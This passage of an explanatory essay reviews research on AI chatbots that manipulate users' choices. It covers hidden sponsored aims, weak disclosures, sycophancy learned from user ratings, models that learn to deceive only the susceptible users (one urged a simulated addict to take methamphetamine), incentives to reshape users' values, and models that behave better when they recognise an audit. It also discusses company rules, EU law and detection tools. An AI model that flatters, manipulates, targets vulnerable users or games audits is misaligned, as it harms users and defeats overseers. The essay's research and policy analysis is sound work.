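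In the money problems, 61.4 percent of people's choices shifted to a harmful option after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 28.3 percent after the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent for the money problems, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The count also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. Improvements are easier to interpret. In the money problems, 31.7 percent of choices improved after talking to the neutral chatbot, compared with 5.3 percent after the manipulative one. Participants had no real money or friendships at stake, so these results are weaker evidence about real decisions than those of the fund experiment.

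### Who notices?

Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot said afterwards that it had seemed biased. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it had promoted. The average accuracy in the first table is low mainly because the researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who had noticed nothing. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6 percent noticed a bias. It also persuaded fewer people, but it still sold sponsored books nearly twice as often as the search page.

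In Sabour and colleagues' study, 13.2 percent of people who discussed money problems with the manipulative chatbot mentioned a hidden motive without being asked directly about one, as did 8.1 percent of those who discussed emotional problems. More people may have suspected one without mentioning it. Even so, 86.4 percent of people who discussed emotional problems with the manipulative chatbot called it helpful, compared with 87.1 percent for the neutral one.

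Investors were slightly less satisfied when the chatbot had talked them into the worse fund. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the neutrally presented chatbot 3.75 on average when it had promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it had promoted the better one. A company with thousands of ratings could detect that difference, but a single investor couldn't, because she doesn't know how satisfied she would have been with better advice.

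Adverts in a chatbot's replies may even make the replies more appealing. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to replies without adverts, with unlabelled adverts or with labelled ones. People found the replies with unlabelled adverts more credible and helpful than those without any. They generally noticed the product mentions but did not necessarily think of them as adverts.

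Tang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for general travel ideas and receives a detailed itinerary for Japan, because the advertiser is an organisation that promotes travel there. She may never learn what else she could have done with her holiday. An advert like this can lead someone to adopt an intermediate goal before she has compared it with any alternatives. If Ana asked how to get a secure income and received an accurate week-by-week plan for applying to the college, she might check each step carefully without asking whether an apprenticeship would give her the same income and leave her evenings free.

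### Why disclosure helped so little

With labels and a warning, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that disclosure might have lowered the share by as much as 12 points, or not at all. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the share far above the neutral chatbot's 26.8 percent. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

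Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not use them when judging what the chatbot said. A label on a search result explains why the result is there, but the label on the chatbot's recommendation did not disclose that the chatbot had also written more warmly about that book and found faults with the others.

In the fund experiment, investors learned that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund earned the bonus. A disclosure this vague, like "we may receive a commission", gives an investor little to act on. If she had ignored the bank's chatbot, she would have avoided its bad advice but also missed its good advice. Because the researchers picked the promoted fund at random, the good and bad advice roughly cancelled out, and about as many investors chose correctly with the bank's chatbot as with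 no advice. Real banks, by contrast, have a reason to promote whichever product earns them more. The result shows that a vague disclosure failed, but not whether "the bank earns more if you choose this fund" would have worked better.

Disclosure is also a weak safeguard with human advisers. Professional advisers whose interest was disclosed in the same way reduced correct choices to 38.4 percent, and the difference between them and the chatbots could be due to chance. Lay advisers were clearly less effective at promoting the worse fund.

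Some people never see the disclosure. Tang and colleagues placed it in the bottom right corner in their trial, and 49 percent of participants noticed no adverts even with a disclosure. Very few clicked on the disclosure. Several people asked the chatbot about its adverts or how it made money, so they relied on the adviser to explain its own conflict of interest. Those who received the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, which gives a company that wants to be trusted a reason to make the disclosure easy to miss.

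### Tactics and ordinary arguments

The persuasive bookseller seldom told outright lies. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, praised it, and linked it to what the reader had said she liked. It also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions. The researchers did not control which techniques the chatbot used, so it may have used these more with people who were already easier to persuade. Still, its approach resembles that of the adviser who gives Ana only the favourable figure, a selection that can mislead her even if each sentence is defensible.

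Sabour and colleagues tested a third chatbot with the same hidden aim as the manipulative one and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. Harmful shifts occurred in 59.6 percent of the money problems and 41.5 percent of the emotional ones, almost the same rates as without the list, so the hidden aim alone was apparently enough for GPT-4o to steer people.

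*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, examines this question on a larger scale, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two funds, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. They then either talked to a model that secretly favoured one side or read cards that were just as one-sided. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

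Two versions of the model had the same hidden aim. One was told to use manipulative tactics, and the other was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and social pressure. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the first version and 8.8 percent of replies from the second, which had not been told to use them.

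More tactics did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy studies, both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. In the finance studies, the version that used tactics was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing them or getting people to invest their bonus. In the health studies, only the version told to use tactics reversed more preferences than the cards did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

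Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions. Attacks on opponents and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more change in their beliefs. These are only correlations, and a few may be due to chance because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The results agree with the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that recognisable tactics poorly predict how far someone's beliefs move. They do not show that manipulation fails, because Akbulut and colleagues counted any change in the intended direction as a success, whether the model achieved it by honest argument or by deceit. The comparison with one-sided cards also measures only how much a conversation adds to already slanted material.

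Factual claims, including false ones, can be the most effective way to steer people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with information, increased its influence more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

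This makes it hard to recognise honest advice by the amount of evidence in it. An adviser that gives Ana twenty figures about nursing looks much like the adviser who told her everything relevant, and she can't check all twenty. The trade-off applies to the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, so it does not prove that accurate arguments must be weak. The chatbot that promoted the better fund was very persuasive.

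### Steering that nobody planned

In all these experiments, someone wrote the aim into the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot can also acquire an aim in training. Developers typically have a model produce several replies to the same question. People, or a second model trained to predict their judgements, score the replies, and training makes the kinds that score higher more likely. Useful answers usually score well. But if 70 percent of users approve when the chatbot agrees with them and 60 percent approve when it corrects a mistake, training on approval alone will favour agreement, even though nobody intended it to.

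Users do not always reward agreement. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful. But Sharma and colleagues found that users rated real conversations more favorably than average when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A system trained on such ratings could learn to agree with users who reward agreement and to be frank with the rest.

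In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking or advice on what to do. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users to get good ratings. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to such behaviour, a model could learn to identify them and treat everyone else normally.

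This kind of targeting increases the model's total reward because it does not reduce the reward from other users. It is also hard to detect. An inspector who tested the model with 50 randomly chosen users would have a chance of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, of meeting none of the people it exploits. However, the users in the experiment were language models, and real people may be less consistent about what they reward.

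Later work found a similar effect when models compete for customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt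 slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company's explanation is an informed judgement about several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings as an experiment would.

### When a system gains by changing its user

A flatterer adapts to what people already want. A system may also score better by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much someone values it, and most methods for training AI treat it as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. A system that tries to satisfy people as they go along then maximises:

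total score = Σ_t R(outcome at time t, judged by the person's values at time t)

Because the system can affect both the outcome and the values, it can raise its score by improving Ana's situation or by making her easier to please.

Suppose the company behind Ana's adviser asks her a year later how satisfied she is and trains the adviser on her answer. Her true chance of a secure income with the degree is 0.4, so the adviser has no mistake to correct. It can leave her values alone, or it can talk about careers until her evenings with her parents are worth only 5 to her.

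| What the adviser does | Ana's choice | Score by her old values | Score by her values a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her values alone | stays | 30 | 30 |
| Makes her care less about her evenings | enrols | 20 | 35 |

The adviser gains 5 points from a change that leaves her worse off by her original values. She may sincerely report being satisfied, so the survey would not reveal the loss.

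How the company measures satisfaction determines whether the adviser has a reason to make her care less or more about her evenings. The table subtracts the evenings she would lose from the degree's score. Suppose the survey instead adds the evenings she keeps to the score for staying. Staying then scores 30 + 20 = 50, and enrolling after the change scores only 40, so the adviser has no reason to make her care less. It has a reason to make her care more, because staying would score 70 if her evenings came to be worth 40 to her. The two ways of counting always favor the same choice while her values are fixed, but they reward opposite changes to her values once the adviser can influence them.

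Scoring the adviser by Ana's original values removes its reason to change them but creates another problem. Suppose her parents are about to tell her that they would like some evenings to themselves, and that after hearing this she would value her evenings at 5 and happily enrol. Enrolling still scores 20 by her original values, and staying scores 30. The adviser would therefore score higher if the conversation never took place.

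Carroll and colleagues consider eight ways of deciding which values should count. They find that each either allows influence people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it withholds useful help. Developers therefore face the difficulty Lang described, whether to keep to a user's earlier values or adopt her present ones, when they choose a training objective, before anyone uses the adviser.

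How strongly this applies to current chatbots depends on how developers train them. A system has little incentive to reshape someone's values over a year if it is rewarded only for the rating of its next reply, and more if it is rewarded for long conversations, returning customers or later satisfaction. This can happen without the system planning it, because if remarks that make family life seem dull happen to come before high scores, training will make such remarks more common. So far the evidence for this danger is mostly mathematical or comes from simulated users. Rahman and colleagues measured a shift toward achievement in real people, but their experiment does not show that any chatbot had learned to produce that shift because doing so was rewarded.

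## Which safeguards and rules are meant to keep advice honest?

A chatbot can acquire an aim of its own from a line in its instructions or from the way a company trains it. AI companies have published rules against both, the European Union has banned the most harmful cases, and researchers have begun to test tools that warn people during a conversation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

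Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, distinguishes what a user asks for from the final goals behind her request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants her whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it her way. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider a user's long-term well-being without being paternalistic, to avoid flattery, and to encourage only reliance that she would endorse on reflection.

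Businesses that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict the topics it discusses without giving a reason. But whatever an operator instructs, Claude should not deceive users in ways that could harm them, withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or psychologically manipulate them against those interests. Anthropic's examples of manipulation include creating false urgency and exploiting emotions.

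Anthropic's general standards of honesty include being non-manipulative, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. That rules out manipulating people for their own good, which the words "against their own interests" might seem to permit. Under those standards, Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Asking Ana to picture her regret at fifty could meet that condition if such regret is common, but not if the adviser exaggerates it.

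OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example close to Ana's case. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it.

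thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model should check with a person who might not endorse her own request on reflection, or who might want an opportunity she hasn't noticed. This is a long way from the first Model Spec of 2024, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as thezvi records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, that default would have discouraged a chatbot from correcting Ana's estimate of her chances.

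In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI also commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that a company gives a model before the conversation starts. This promise is one of the "red-line principles" that, according to thezvi, the October rewrite left unchanged. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue.

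### One request from Ana

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she wants a secure income and asks for help writing her application for the nursing degree. A week earlier, she had mentioned that she spends her evenings with her parents. The chatbot finds that 70 percent of graduates get a secure income but only 40 percent of students finish. As before, her chance of a secure income is then 46 percent if she is a typical student, so the degree scores 26 and staying scores 30.

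| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot mention the completion rate unasked? | yes, because it bears on her final goal | yes, because she might not endorse her request once she knew |
| May it take her evenings into account? | yes, but without assuming too much about what she "really" wants | yes, if it says so and lets her correct it |
| What if she still wants to apply? | it can voice concerns, then should help | it should help her pursue her own decision |
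| May it praise the plan because she seems excited? | no, that would be sycophantic | no, unless she explicitly asks for a one-sided case |
| What if the college runs the chatbot and wants the rate hidden? | it should refuse if hiding the rate damages her interests | the college must stay within OpenAI's limits, but the promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's own products |

The two companies would probably want similar answers. In a good reply, the chatbot would offer to help with the application, give both figures, say it is assuming her evenings still matter to her, and leave the choice to her. Neither company settles how prominently the chatbot should show the completion rate, or whether it should mention an apprenticeship she never asked about. thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

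OpenAI relies more on rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character and judgement. Anthropic concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but thinks judgement works better in situations nobody foresaw. The rule about visible assumptions is easier to check, because an outside inspector can read a transcript and see whether Ana's adviser stated its assumptions. It would be much harder for the inspector to establish whether the adviser's help came from genuine care.

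Both companies also appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection. This standard works well for telling Ana the completion rate, because she would want to know it whatever her values are. It works less well once a conversation has changed the values she reflects with.

Anthropic also requires businesses that use Claude to have a qualified person oversee decisions that affect health, finances or livelihoods, and to tell the people affected that they used AI. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports these requirements as part of a revised usage policy that takes effect on November 12, 2026, and Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* notes that they existed before the revision. They might oblige the college to have a careers adviser available to review Claude's recommendations, though the college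 could argue that Ana makes the decision herself.

These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are voluntary. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks under its plan, the Frontier Safety Framework.

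The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if that change would be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

This threshold concerns what a model can do, and at what scale. If a college used a chatbot to talk a few hundred people into the wrong degree, the harm would probably be too small to count under it, however dishonest each conversation was. A model could also reach the threshold while giving every user honest advice, because the danger is what someone else might do with the model. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro suit this threshold because they counted both honest and dishonest influence.

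### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Since August 2025, offenders have risked fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ban covers selling, deploying or using a system, but only if the system meets several conditions at once. These conditions are demanding, as the example of the adviser that hides the completion rate shows.

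The *technique* must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work beyond a person's awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count misleading information as deception, so quoting only the 70 percent could qualify.

The technique must have the *objective or the effect* of distorting behaviour, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the college intended the distortion. The Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. A chatbot that learned to exploit the users who approve of flattery could therefore fall under the ban even though nobody designed it to do so, although a defence lawyer could use the word "purposefully" to argue otherwise.

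The distortion of behaviour must be *material*, meaning that the person makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. Ana's case fits because she enrols when she would otherwise have stayed. It would not fit if the college had only strengthened a choice she was going to make anyway.

The distortion must also come from *appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision*. Ana thinks her chance is 70 percent when it is 46, and she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It is harder to say whether the adviser that gives her all the figures and then dwells on future regret meets this condition, because she has the information but may weigh it badly.

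Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm* to her, another person or a group. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Ana's loss of 4 points on her own scale might amount to a year's fees and some unhappy evenings, and a court could reasonably disagree with her about whether that is significant. The steering in most of the experiments would not cause enough harm to meet this condition. People who picked a sponsored book lost little or nothing, and investors who chose the worse fund lost about 2 percent.

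The Commission says lawful persuasion differs from manipulation mainly in being open. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but should be transparent about what the system is for, give accurate and relevant information, and leave people free to judge it. Ordinary lawful advertising is not banned merely because it influences people. Nor does the ban cover one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. The ban therefore allows some influence that Anthropic's honesty standards would rule out.

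The guidelines do not bind courts, which have the final word on what the article means. For a case as ordinary as Ana's, older European consumer law may be more useful. It prohibits a business from leaving out important information if doing so is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and it does not require significant harm.

### Asking first, showing omissions and keeping adverts out

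If an adviser asks Ana about her aims before giving any figures, it can record her values before the conversation influences them. Patient decision aids also ask about values, though the trials don't show how much of the benefit comes from those questions. An adviser should ask what matters to her rather than which option she prefers, because a sycophantic system can agree with a preference she states, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

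An adviser could also state what it left out. Listing everything would overwhelm Ana with detail, but the adviser could give the strongest fact against its own recommendation and say how a different answer would change the result. For example, it could tell her that with a 46 percent chance, the degree is better only if she values her evenings at less than 16. This would counter selective evidence because she would no longer have to guess what was missing. But none of the experiments on hidden aims tested this, and a dishonest adviser could disclose a trivial omission while hiding the important one.

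Labels have done little to separate advertising from advice, as the sponsored books showed. Keeping the commercial aim away from the model looks more promising, since the bookselling chatbot steered people strongly only when instructed to persuade. A company could go further and run its adverts through a separate system, so that the model writing the advice is given no information about who has paid. Someone outside the company would still need to verify this and check that the company had not trained the model on sales.

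### Tools that flag manipulative tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a warning system called DISARM in a study of 488 Americans. All of them asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money toward risky decisions. About half used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged suspicious replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

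Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. This is a large effect compared with that of the "Sponsored" labels, possibly because DISARM pointed to particular words and named a motive. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so nobody knows which of them reduced the shift.

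Their result also depends on access to the chatbot's plans. The chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task agreed with them barely more often than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. The college would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans, so Ana could not yet rely on a tool like this. A developer could use such plans to stop a manipulative reply before it reached her, provided the plans accurately reflected what the model was doing.

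Another gap is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. People who used DISARM rated the chatbot as less ethical and reliable, as they should have, but they might have become just as suspicious of an honest adviser that DISARM wrongly tagged a few times. A fair test would include honest chatbots and count it against DISARM when people rejected correct advice.

Even with the warnings, 40.5 percent of users' messages showed no resistance. People disputed the content of the advice about six times as often as they questioned the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system, when the best response may be to leave.

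A tool that flags manipulative tactics can't easily help with omissions. If the college's adviser never mentions the completion rate, its reply contains no phrase for the tool to highlight.

### Audits with a known best answer

Auditors can catch omissions by testing an adviser on cases where they already know what it should recommend, as in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. To test the college's adviser, an auditor could invent pairs of applicants who differ only in one decisive fact. For example, an applicant who is certain to finish the degree should enrol, but an otherwise identical applicant with the typical 40 percent chance of finishing should not.

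Suppose the adviser recommends the degree to 95 of 100 applicants who should enrol and to 90 of 100 who should not. Its advice is right for nearly everyone in the first group, but it hardly depends on whether the applicant should enrol. An honest adviser would recommend the degree far more often to the first group than to the second. An auditor can also use this comparison to check Klenk's charge of indifference to reasons without knowing anyone's intentions. The auditor could then repeat the test without the college's instructions to find out whether the bias comes from the college or from the underlying model.

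Detecting an adviser that misleads only a few susceptible people would take a larger audit. If it exploits 2 percent of users, an auditor needs a random sample of 149 users to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one it exploits. The auditor would find the problem sooner by making some of the fictional applicants lonely, trusting or desperate for approval.

Models may also behave better when they recognise an audit. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Auditors should therefore copy the style of real conversations and compare the results with a sample of the advice customers receive.

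These audits work because the auditor decides how much each imaginary applicant values her evenings. They show whether an adviser respects values someone has written down, but not whether it changes a real person's values.

### A test for Ana's adviser

To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who are really considering the degree. They could randomly assign them to the college's adviser, to a general chatbot with no commercial instructions, or to a single page with all the figures. A fourth group would answer the same questions but receive nothing until the end.

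Researchers would measure beliefs before and after the advice by asking how many of 100 people who start the degree will end up with a secure income (the correct answer is 46). They would measure values by asking how many evenings a week a person would give up for a certain income. They would record each person's choice, then give everyone the full figures before the application deadline, so that no one enrolled because of information the experiment had left out. Six months later, they would show participants their transcripts and the adviser's instructions, and ask whether they accept having been advised that way.

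The four measures are useful because different faults leave different traces. The table shows what might happen to people like Ana, who started by valuing their evenings at 20 and their chance at 40 percent:

| What the adviser did | Belief about the chance | Value of the evenings | Choice | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all the figures | 46% | 20 | stays | likely |
| Hid the completion rate | 70% | 20 | enrols | unlikely once she sees the rate |
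| Gave all the figures but dwelt on careers | 46% | 15 | enrols | possible, by her new values |
| Told her to enrol and she deferred | 40% | 20 | enrols | uncertain |

A study that recorded only choices could not distinguish between the last three, and recording only beliefs would give the third adviser the highest score. Later endorsement is the weakest measure on its own because the third adviser may have changed the values behind it, so researchers should also ask people at the start which kinds of influence they would accept.

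Such a trial would need more people than most have had so far. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people in each group. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 0.2 standard deviation shift in values would take about 400 per group. A college is unlikely to pay for that, but a regulator or a model's developer could run it once for a widely used adviser and then repeat the cheaper audit whenever the model or its instructions changed.

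## Should an AI system help people choose their intermediate goals?

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot only to improve her application for the nursing degree. Her draft says she is applying because 70 percent of graduates find secure work, but that figure has fallen to 40 percent since the local hospital cut its recruitment. Suppose also that she is sure to finish the degree, and that her chance of a secure income without it is still 30 percent. If she values a secure income at 100 and the evenings she would lose to studying at 20, she expects the degree to score 50 (70 minus 20). It actually scores 20 (40 minus 20), less than the 30 she would get without it.

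People disagree about how far the chatbot should go beyond her request. Here is what Ana would receive under five different views:

| What the system should do | What Ana receives |
|---|---|
| Answer only what she asks | A better-written application that still contains the old figure |
| Correct factual errors about means | The current figure and the improved application |
| Serve the preferences she would have if informed | The current figure, and advice that she would probably rather not apply, given how much she seems to value her evenings |
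| Question her and reason with her | The current figure, and questions about what she wants the job for and whether 40 percent is enough |
| Protect her long-term interests | An argument for whatever the system judges best for her, and perhaps no application until she has reconsidered |

### Answering only what she asks

Ana may have good reasons to apply that she never mentioned, such as wanting to look after people. A chatbot that only does what she asks doesn't have to guess those reasons. It also gives the company behind it fewer chances to influence her, because the company could use any remark she didn't ask for to steer her choice.

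However, following instructions too literally can defeat their purpose. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, an AI system trained to maximise its score in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel reports that technical researchers largely agree that AI should do what people intend rather than exactly what they say.

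That doesn't help Ana, because she does intend to apply, and as Gabriel points out, an intention can itself rest on false information. A defender of restraint could reply that she is free to ask the chatbot to check her facts, but she has no reason to ask, since she thinks the figure is right. The reply works better for matters outside the request, such as the diet of someone who wants a recipe translated. Ana's mistake is in the text she asked the chatbot to improve.

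### Correcting the facts and stopping there

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, including by correcting errors nobody asked about. It argues that a misinformed person may act against her own goals, so an assistant can support her agency by contradicting her. In these tests, a simulated user sends a paragraph much like Ana's draft, full of information with one false item, and makes no request. The assistant passes if it corrects the false item.

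On this view, the chatbot should stop after giving the figure because it doesn't know what her evenings are worth to her. With the right figure, she can work out the rest by her own values.

Ana's values may also depend on factual beliefs, so it is not obvious where the chatbot should stop correcting her. Perhaps she values her evenings at 20 partly because she thinks her parents would be lonely without her, when in fact they would like some time to themselves. If the chatbot should correct her belief about jobs, it is not obvious why it shouldn't correct her belief about her parents. It might also correct so many small errors that she overlooks the important one.

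A defender can answer with a narrower rule, that the system should correct a mistake when the person has stated it, the system has good evidence about it, and it could change her decision. The employment figure meets all three conditions. If it had fallen only to 60 percent, the degree would still have scored 40, and the chatbot could have fixed the number in the draft without further comment. The chatbot has no evidence about what Ana's parents want, so it should leave that subject to them.

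### Serving the preferences she would have if informed

Gabriel also considers a system that does what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Such a system would avoid many errors caused by ignorance and poor reasoning. Philosophers had already developed the idea of rational, informed preferences to explain what makes something good for a person.

One well-known version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, as *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells it, a dehydrated tourist called Lonnie can drink milk or water. Water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants. Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances. He then asks this idealized person, A+, "what he would want his non-idealized self A to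 want" (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007).

The question is this roundabout because A+ has different needs from A. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Similarly, a fully informed Ana would have no use for an employment report but would want the real Ana to read one.

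Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. A commenter on crazy88's essay describes how a machine might apply the idea: it would model how a person decides, separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the decision again. For Ana, it would keep her values of 100 and 20, change her belief from 0.7 to 0.4, and find that she would rather stay. A real system couldn't separate her values from her beliefs by looking at her choices alone.

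Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. According to crazy88's summary of his objections, a person's fully informed self would give different advice at different ages, and it is unclear which advice should count. Sobel also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prejudice them about the next. An ideal adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. By then it might be unable to judge each life as it did while living it, or the process might have driven it mad. It might also look down on the ordinary person's limited life and conclude that she would be better off dead.

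Rosati doubts that a person would have reason to care what such an adviser wanted. Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's point with a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her loves it. Rosati also argues that an adviser able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and a determinedly insensitive one would need a personality so changeable that it would have no standpoint from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

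These criticisms are weaker against a modest version of the idea. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about a person's options, but not to one who knows only what that person could come to know. Murphy (1999) points out that one of these theorists, Richard Brandt, required knowledge only of established facts. Ana doesn't have to live several lives to learn that fewer graduates now find secure work. crazy88 argues that an AI system needs only a reasonably accurate guide to what is good for someone, while a philosopher defining the good needs an account that works in every case. A system might, for example, simulate versions of a person at different stages of life and let them vote. That would deal with the conflicting advice and avoid the amnesia, though crazy88 concedes that the voters could still look down on the real person.

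*Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, quotes a different puzzle from David Enoch. People make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. So if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why her informed desires should count for more than her actual ones. This is a serious problem for a theory of value but not for Ana's chatbot, because she already wants a secure income, and whether the degree leads to one doesn't depend on what she wants.

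The greater practical danger is that the system misjudges what Ana values. With a 40 percent chance, the degree is still the better choice if her evenings are worth less than 10 to her. If they are worth 8 and the chatbot assumes 20, it will talk her out of the right decision while claiming to express her informed view. Telling her about the threshold of 10 would be safer, because she could then notice the mistake. Gabriel adds that informed and rational people can still want to harm themselves or others, so a system with this aim would still need limits.

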